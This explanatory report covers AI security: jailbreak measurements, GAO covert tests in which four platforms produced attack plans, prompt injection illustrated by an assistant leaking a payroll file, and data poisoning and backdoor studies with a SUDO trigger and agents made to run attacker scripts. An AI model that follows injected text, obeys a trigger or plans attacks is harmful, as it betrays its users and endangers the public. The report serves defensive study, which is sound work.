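Part of Fable 5's advantage came from empty replies. It returned text for only 56.1% of the attacks, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attacks that got text back, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Franco takes this to mean that the models differ little in their resistance to search once they answer. That may be true, but the requests Fable 5 answered were probably not a random selection. An empty reply also protects the public as well as a written refusal does, though honest users lose out if they get empty replies too.

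Missing replies can't explain the PAP results. Among attacks that got a reply, the rates were 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, in the same order. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and did not rerun Fable 5 with it, which might account for some of the gap between the two models. Franco therefore stands by the direction of the difference but not its exact size. A stronger attacker would not explain why TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1.

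The models were also vulnerable to different kinds of requests. Over PAP and TAP together, attacks seeking cybersecurity help succeeded 9.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 and about 1% or less on the Fable models. Attacks seeking help with psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation. These category rates are more useful than the overall ranking for choosing a model for a particular job. The tests left out operators' own instructions, filters and monitoring, which would probably lower attack success rates in real use.

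### Covert tests of four public platforms

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that ordinary people use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October and released to the public in November, describes the tests. GAO randomly assigned two of the products to a scenario about a bomb attack meant to kill many people, and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

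According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the GAO findings, the investigators posed as ordinary subscribers with little knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each new message on the platform's last answers, and this worked on all four. Franco found much the same contrast, except that here a person adapted the messages. The investigators had intended to give up on a platform after 24 working hours, but each one produced an attack plan in less than 12.

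GAO checked the plans as far as it safely could, without building or attacking anything. Investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electricity companies, looked for the suggested materials in shops, and visited suggested locations. The site visits turned up errors, including walls that blocked the view of a target and misplaced roads, as Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO still judged all four plans viable, meaning that a person could probably carry them out, though the attack might not succeed.

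Every platform refused requests, removed material or suspended an account at some point, but none of this stopped the investigators from getting a plan. One company suspended the covert account only after testing had ended. Brinsa notes that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT answers from the test and found that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO, however, counted the overall result as a failure. Both assessments could be right, since a plan can be built up from answers that each look acceptable.

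These tests show that determined amateurs could get past each platform's safeguards, but not how often they would succeed. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators tested each platform only once and did not reveal which one produced which plan. The results therefore can't be used to rank the companies. All four told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, but did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request.

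### How long an expert needs

A success rate is a poor measure of how hard the attacker had to work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this more directly by timing its own experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) puts the times at 10 minutes and 7 hours. The experts were looking for a universal jailbreak, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

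This large improvement did not extend to all types of misuse or all models. Davies reports that jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. AISI broke every system it tested. Davies credits the gains to work on safeguards, since more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak.

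Only one person has to spend the seven hours finding a universal jailbreak. If they share it, the next user may need only minutes to use it, until the developer blocks it. Hours of expert work also became a less useful measure in February 2026, when AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Cost in dollars may be a better measure for automated attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Franco recorded hundreds of successes against Fable 5, but the two results are compatible because Franco's requests covered a much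 wider range of harms and very few of those successes involved cybersecurity.

### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

People often say that jailbreaks matter less than these figures suggest because the answers are poor. The argument has some merit, since a model that has to decode a cipher and stay in character while it works on a chemistry problem might well do the chemistry badly.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) turned the idea into a measurement. The researchers took questions with known answers, made a model refuse them, jailbroke it, and checked whether the answers it then gave were correct. If *B* is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse, and *J* is its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak got an answer, the tax is

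(*B* − *J*) / *B*.

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has paid a tax of 25%.

Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. They tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a motivated attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets of questions, so an attacker who wants good answers can do better by jailbreaking a strong model than by using a weaker one that needs no jailbreak.

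Much of the accuracy loss in weaker models came from failing to decode the disguised question. Accuracy also tended to fall more on tasks that needed more reasoning, although five sets of questions are too few to be sure of the pattern. Opus 4.6 lost just 2% of its accuracy under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, probably because the method adds text that misleads the classifier and leaves the question unchanged.

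Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect stand-in for a harmful project, in which one wrong step can ruin the rest. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average, even though the model was a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. The objection may therefore still hold for long, difficult projects, at least with the clumsier jailbreaks, but it is much weaker for someone who wants a few facts from a strong model.

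Another common reply is that the information is available elsewhere. GAO agrees that the information its investigators obtained was not new, but says the platforms assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. How much that helps a would-be attacker depends on what they could have done with a search engine and more time.

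## Prompt injection, or hijacking an agent through what it reads

A prompt injection can appear in an email, a web page or a code comment, and a model that reads it may follow it against the wishes of its user or operator. The attacker doesn't need an account with the AI service and may never learn which model read the text.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, uses the term "prompt injection" more broadly. Besides indirect injection and direct injection, which a user types in, it includes supply-chain injection, in which an attacker plants text in training data or in a document collection that the model searches. Tampering with training data is data poisoning, which works differently. A planted document that an agent later retrieves works much like a hostile web page, so it makes sense to count it as indirect injection.

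These attacks have different victims. Suppose an airline runs a booking chatbot. A customer who gets it to explain how to make a poison has jailbroken it, because the developer trained it to refuse. A customer who gets it to grant a refund that the airline's rules forbid has used direct injection, and the airline pays. If hidden text on a hotel's website makes the chatbot cancel an innocent traveller's flight, that is indirect injection.

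### Why the model can't just ignore the document

A spreadsheet can display a cell containing the words "delete all files" without deleting anything, because the program treats the cell's contents as data. A language model has no equivalent rule. It receives everything as one stretch of text and uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the earlier words, wherever they came from, as it produces each new one. Wang and colleagues describe injection as a competition for attention, in which hostile text draws weight away from the system prompt.

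Developers train models to give the operator's and user's instructions priority over those in documents. This is hard to learn because the model still has to understand a document's instructions to do its job. An email that says "please send the signed form by Friday" contains an instruction, and a good summary should mention it. The model has to report the request but act on it only if the user wants it to.

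Attackers also try to hide the hostile text from people. In 27 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the text was hard to spot, for example because it was encoded, buried in a long document or invisible in an image. Four of the papers describe attacks on models that review scientific work, which an author might use to get a better score.

### From an email to a leaked file

Take an accountant whose assistant can read email, open files on the company's drive and send messages.

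1. A stranger sends the accountant an ordinary-looking email about an invoice. Lower down, in text too pale to see, it asks for the latest payroll file to go to an outside address.
2. The next morning, the accountant asks the assistant to summarise the unread email.
3. The model calls the email tool. The software fetches twelve messages and adds their text to what the model has already received.
4. The model should now write the summary. Instead, it treats the hidden request as part of the job and asks for the payroll file.
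5. The software checks whether the accountant's account has access to the file. It does, so the software returns the contents.
6. The model calls the email tool again, and the software sends the file to the stranger.
7. The model writes a normal summary of the twelve messages, and the accountant notices nothing.

The attack depended on the model's mistake in step 4, and on the software giving the model enough access for that mistake to do harm. The stranger didn't steal a password or exploit a bug in the email program. The access check in step 5 worked as designed, but it only confirmed that the accountant was allowed to open the file. Nothing checked whether the accountant had asked for it.

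Anthropic uses a similar example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and notes that any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed.

### Tools, memory and other agents

Each new tool can give hostile text another way in, give a hijacked agent another way to do harm, or both. An agent that reads outside text from three sources and can take four harmful actions has twelve possible routes from a source to an action. A fourth source adds four more routes, even if the agent can take no new actions. Not every route will work, but a developer who tests each tool separately could miss the ones that need two tools. In the accountant's case, reading email and opening files were harmless until the assistant could also send something out.

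An assistant with permission to open one folder can leak only that folder, while one with an administrator's account might leak or delete everything the company has. People tend to grant broad permissions because an assistant that keeps asking for access isn't much help.

Memory makes an attack last longer. Many agents save notes between sessions, and Wang and colleagues include attacks that plant instructions in those notes. If the accountant's assistant had saved "always copy invoices to this address" as a preference, deleting the email would not remove the instruction. The assistant would read it again in every later session and might follow it each time.

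Attacks can also spread through messages between agents, and the survey includes attacks of this kind. Suppose a hijacked agent sends the hostile instruction to *k* others, and each of them follows it and passes it on with probability *q*. On average, each hijacked agent hijacks *kq* more. With *k* = 5 and *q* = 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the attack soon dies out. With *k* = 20 and the same *q*, the average is 2, so the number of newly hijacked agents doubles at each step until few new targets are left. The attack spreads in the second case only because more agents read each message, as the model is equally robust in both. An agent may also be more likely to follow a hostile instruction from another agent than from a stranger, since it normally has good reason to do what the agents it works with ask.

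### When the user wants the instructions followed

So far, the documents have contained instructions that the user would reject. But people often ask agents to follow instructions they haven't read. A programmer might say "set up this project as the README file describes", referring to the page of directions that comes with a piece of software. An agent that refused to take instructions from documents couldn't do that task.

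Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks, because the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way. They describe five kinds, each with a matching attack:

- The user names the tool to use next, and the attack makes the agent use another.
- The agent has to copy a detail, such as an account number, and the attack substitutes a false one.
- The user gives an if–then rule, and the attack supplies a false fact that triggers the wrong branch.
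- The agent has to calculate something, such as the lowest price, and the attack corrupts the reasoning.
- The user tells the agent to follow a document, and the attack adds a command that goes beyond what the user meant to allow.

The definition is hardest to apply to the last kind. The README might contain an instruction to install three packages, which the programmer wants the agent to follow, and another to upload the programmer's passwords, which is an injection. The two could have the same grammar, so telling them apart requires knowing what the programmer authorised as well as reading the text. Sometimes the programmer hasn't decided. Some users would accept an instruction to turn on anonymous usage statistics, for example, and others wouldn't. The definition covers these cases with the words "against the wishes of its user or operator", but applying it means working out from a very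 short request what someone wanted.

The false-fact attack is different because it may contain no instructions. If the user says "cancel the trip if the airport is closed" and a fake news page says the airport is closed, the agent will follow the user's instruction and still do the wrong thing. A human assistant could make the same mistake. This is better described as ordinary deception, since a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still fall for it, although Wang and colleagues count it as prompt injection. In their tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, the strictest defences nearly eliminated attacks that switched tools but did little against false facts.

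Of the 41 defences in the survey, 34 can't support context-dependent tasks, because they accept only the user's own prompt as a source of instructions. The five earlier benchmarks that the survey examined didn't include such tasks, so a defence could score well on them by blocking things that real users want.

### From a public contest to a benchmark

In a 2025 contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute and others, attacks succeeded at least occasionally against every model, Dziemian and colleagues report. Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, with the institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI developers as partners. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. The attacks are meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending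 money.

Gray Swan removed duplicates, chose 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models, and replayed them against newer models. Models that were targets in the competitions usually do worse on such a benchmark, because competitors wrote many of the attacks with those models in mind. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets.

Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% for Claude Fable 5. Most successes against Fable 5.1 were in computer use, where the 15-attempt rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use.

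Opus 5's score of 4.8% is more than twice the 2.0% it scored in Gray Swan's test when the model was released. Since then, dropping some older models from the comparison let Anthropic add nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rules on safeguards also changed. The model probably didn't get worse, so the difference mainly shows how much a score depends on the set of attacks.

### Attackers that practise on the test

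Replaying old attacks can't show how a model would handle an attacker who keeps inventing new ones, so the card also reports three tests with attacks that Gray Swan or Anthropic developed against earlier Claude models. In the coding and computer use tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, practised on the test scenarios beforehand and then made 200 attempts at each. Anthropic designed the browser test, which allowed ten attempts at each scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended thinking and had no safeguards specific to prompt injection.

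| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 2.50%, 6 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 6.04%, 18 of 110 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 | 0.28%, 2 of 110 |

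On the benchmark, replayed attacks against Fable 5.1 almost never worked in coding and worked more often in computer use, but the trained attacker did far better in coding. Gray Swan had built a stronger attacker for coding, and the card reports no such upgrade for computer use, so these results don't show that computer use is now the safer setting. Computer use has improved, though. In a similar test of Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year, attacks succeeded on 11 of 14 goals.

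Anthropic regards the stronger coding attacker as a stress test, because real attackers usually can't practise on their target's exact task, and repeated failures may give them away. This reasoning seems fair for a company's private systems, but it is less reassuring for popular open-source tools, which attackers can install and practise on for as long as they like.

Safeguards reduced most of these rates. Anthropic's probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, cut the stronger attacker's success rate on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In the browser, probes combined with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. The browser product, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes, so the unprotected rates in the table don't apply to its users.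 All the successful browser attacks were in scenarios that Anthropic judged low-severity.

### When another model answers

Much of Fable 5.1's weakness in coding came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable 5.1's classifier for dangerous cybersecurity requests is triggered, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8 to answer. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, the system passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. Dividing the overall success rate by that share suggests that attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the requests Opus 4.8 answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

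The browser results are similar but less extreme. The system fell back to an older model in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. About 12% of attempts with a fallback succeeded, compared with under 1% of the rest.

A safeguard against misuse can thus make prompt injection easier. The classifier is meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, but here it switched an honest user's task to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The effect didn't appear on the benchmark of replayed attacks, where both models failed rarely and at about the same rate, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed it.

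Fable 5.1's perfect record on 2,826 requests probably overstates its resistance to prompt injection. The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and the remaining ones may have carried weaker attacks. A fairer comparison would send the same attacks to both models with the classifier switched off.

The rates for Fable 5.1 also can't be assumed to hold for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and says that Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. If those safeguards redirect a different share of requests, or send them to a different model, the injection rate could change even if Fable 5.2 itself were as robust as Fable 5.1.

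### OpenAI and Google

On Gray Swan's benchmark, the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which attackers broke 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but the figures come from Anthropic's own system card, and the test conditions differed. The Claude models ran without injection safeguards but with their misuse classifiers, while Gray Swan tested the others through their public services, which may have had extra protection. These differences in conditions probably can't explain a gap as large as 1% versus 24%, but the smaller gaps are harder to interpret.

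According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded at nearly 300 times the rate of direct ones, though some of that difference may reflect how hard the two sets of attacks were. If each hostile document independently had a 2.87% chance of hijacking an agent, the agent would have about an even chance of being hijacked after reading 24. OpenAI's 2.87% failure rate is not directly comparable with Fable 5.1's 0.1%, because the two companies used different attacks.

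Older tests are becoming less useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's latest models scored so high on the common robustness tests that the results no longer showed differences between them. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model that searches for attacks, to find weaknesses that those tests miss.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and includes attacks that aim to steal data or install ransomware. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which implies that the model withstood the attacks in the others. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

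A fair ranking of the three companies would need the same attacks, the same number of attempts and the same safeguards. When VentureBeat compared their published security data early in 2026, only Anthropic had given results both with and without safeguards.

### From test results to real attacks

All these rates answer a conditional question: if a hostile text reaches the agent, how often does the agent obey it? The number of successful attacks in real use also depends on how many hostile texts agents come across. If a company's agents read *N* outside documents a month, a share *h* of them are hostile, and a hostile document succeeds with probability *s*, the expected number of hijackings is

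*N* × *h* × *s*.

Suppose *N* is a million and *s* is 1%. If one document in 100,000 is hostile, the company should expect about one hijacking a year. If one in 1,000 is hostile, it should expect ten a month. Therefore, an error in *h* matters as much as an error in *s*, but developers have put far more effort into measuring *s*.

None of the tests above measures *h*, and it would be hard to measure well. Researchers could search a large sample of web pages for planted instructions, but agents don't visit pages at random, and a web search would miss private email and company documents. The share will also change as attackers respond to what works. Counting known incidents could miss attacks too, since a victim like the accountant may never find out.

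The value of *s* in real use is uncertain too. Much hostile text is probably cruder than the attacks in these tests and not written for any particular model, which would make *s* lower than in the tests. But a patient attacker with one valuable target could succeed more often than the average suggests.

EchoLeak was a documented vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that works with a company's email and documents. According to Cross, an attacker could use indirect injection to steal data without the user doing anything. This was similar to the accountant's example, except that the user didn't have to ask for a summary. The discovery of the vulnerability is not in itself evidence that criminals used it.

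Cross also cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. That could help a company decide how much to spend protecting a sensitive system, but the figure is based on past breaches and doesn't measure how likely another one is.

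## Poisoned data and compromised components

Prompt injection works only while hostile text is in the model's context. An attacker can also tamper earlier with the data, weights or software that go into an AI system, and the damage lasts until someone finds it.

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data before the developer trains a model on it. This can create a backdoor, which stays dormant until its trigger appears. It can also change the model's behaviour more generally, such as by making it favour one aircraft maker over another. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker alters a finished component, such as a model file or a software package, somewhere between its maker and its user. This can also create a backdoor, because anyone who has a model's weights can train one into them and publish the result.

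Suppose a bank builds an assistant on a model it has downloaded. Someone may have planted web pages that the model's developer later collected as training data, or retrained the model and uploaded it under a similar name. A package that the bank's programmers installed may also contain code that steals passwords. A malware scanner has a fair chance of catching that code, but it is little use against the tampered models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model need not contain any malicious code, only weights that encode a conditional rule.

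### A fixed number of documents

Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

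The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power well. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and a long run of random tokens. If the attack worked, the finished model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

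The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger means the text is visibly damaged. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

If *n* poisoned documents have *L* tokens each, and a model with *P* weights trains on 20*P* tokens, the poisoned share is

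*nL* / 20*P*.

Doubling the model's size therefore halves the poisoned share. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need if an attack had to poison 0.1% of the data to succeed.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
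| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of poisoned documents by clean ones. It probably also matters that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it teaches the model almost nothing about what should follow the trigger.

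The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the success of backdoors in agents that use tools also depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples. If the poisoned examples outnumber the clean ones, however, the bad behaviour starts to appear without the trigger, which would make it much easier to notice.

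### From gibberish to running commands

The backdoors in the 2025 study made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance and one of the easier behaviours to plant. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had more trouble planting backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass a model's safety training. The study also did not test whether its backdoors would survive post-training, because its models were only pre-trained.

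Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

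One trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an employee of that company might type during normal work. With the file-path trigger and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare string, the largest model reached only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on capability tests.

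Clean post-training had almost no effect on the stronger backdoor, which had a success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking documents, such as manuals and programmers' notes, that stated the rule as a fact. Fake chat transcripts that showed the rule being followed reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but leaves a false belief intact.

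This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish one. A share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 short documents. When the researchers cut this to 2,500 and used the rare string, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries at each. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made a 13-billion-weight model write gibberish. The gibberish result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to plant any backdoor in any model. But 1.4% may understate the danger, because the low-dose tests left out the file-path trigger, which worked about nine times as often at the full dose. All three models also trained on the same amount of text, so these results don't show whether the number of documents needed for a harmful command stays constant as the data grows.

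### Getting poison into the training data

An attacker can put up web pages and hope that a developer collects them, or write on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training set. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters:

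0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Most attempts would fail because the page had no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, although logins and spam filters would block some of those attempts.

The comparison with the 250-document result is loose because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 study were far longer. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of the false claims in place.

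Their own poison consisted of claims that one company was better than its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these claims made up 0.1% of the data, a base model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often. Clean fine-tuning cut this to 2.6 points, and larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The difference may be due to the trigger, since a general preference can show up in any conversation, where ordinary training can weaken it, while a backdoor stays dormant during that training.

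Attackers can also poison shared datasets. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60.

Developers also pay outside contractors to write example answers and rate a model's replies. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned ratings can create a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how easily an attacker could infiltrate the contractors' work.

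Filtering has done poorly so far against small amounts of well-disguised poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Most of the filters found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means catching every poisoned example with no false alarms. Even a good filter may only force the attacker to supply more poison. If it removes 90%, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get through has to get 2,500 into the data before filtering, which is still not many.

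Records of where each piece of data came from, known as its provenance, could help more. Graf and colleagues propose that developers strip out comments or give less weight to pages where anyone can post, though they did not measure the effect. Stripping comments would stop attackers from planting data that way, but would also remove a lot of genuine discussion. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. Developers who have kept good records benefit much more from that advantage.

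### Finding and removing a backdoor

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. Microsoft's scanner tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, and they often repeat parts of those examples when given the markers that normally structure a chat. The scanner then tests the recovered phrases for signs of a trigger, such as drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt or making its output unusually predictable. An incomplete phrase can be enough, because part of a trigger often sets off the backdoor.

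*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%, which would make the scanner hard to use on a site with thousands of models. The scanner also needs access to a model's weights, and it is less reliable when the backdoor produces varied output, such as insecure code.

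A broader benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor, and searching for it was likely to turn up ordinary jailbreaks instead. Knowing that a model is poisoned, without knowing what triggers the backdoor, may be enough for a company that can choose another model, but it doesn't help much if the company has already built its product on this one.

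Further training might remove a backdoor even if nobody can find it. Souly and colleagues found that pre-training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Post-training, however, hardly affected the file-path backdoor.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a more roundabout method on an agent with 8 billion weights. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. Installing the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. After the full method, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases. The better of two versions achieved this in 21 of 22 cases and lowered success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. Huang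 and colleagues still found traces of the old trigger inside the model. They had installed all the original backdoors by fine-tuning, so the method may work less well on backdoors introduced during pre-training.

### Packages, model files and skills

AI products also depend on ordinary third-party software. On 24 March 2026 an attacker compromised LiteLLM, a package that many companies use to connect their programs to language models. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month.

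The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code. A compromised version of Trivy exposed a publishing token, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The attacker used stolen access to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. These versions searched each machine they ran on for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to the attacker. When users reported the attack on the project's public page, the owner's account closed the discussion and hundreds of bots flooded it, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

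LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. At the average download rate, there would have been about 88,000 downloads in that time, though not all of the malicious versions. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, which may include some that were exposed but never ran the malicious code.

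Pinning, which means fixing the exact version of each package, protected users of LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image, but people who had asked for the latest version were affected. A pinned version could still be compromised, because a thief with a publishing token could add a malicious file to an old release. PyPI closed this gap in July by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old, as Willison (2026) reports. Akamai says that Telnyx, another victim of the same campaign, stopped using long-lived publishing credentials, which leaves less for a thief to steal.

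LiteLLM now signs its ready-to-run images. A signature lets users check that the holder of a certain key published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Checking the signature would expose a forged upload unless the attacker had also stolen the key. It wouldn't reveal a backdoor already in a model when its developer signed it.

Model repositories, the sites where people share weights, carry both kinds of risk. A model file can contain poisoned weights, or it can hide ordinary malware that runs when someone loads it, which scanners can look for. Connectors, the programs that link an agent to services such as email, can install a bad package without the user knowing. LiteLLM's warning covered people who had never installed it themselves but whose connectors or agent software depended on it.

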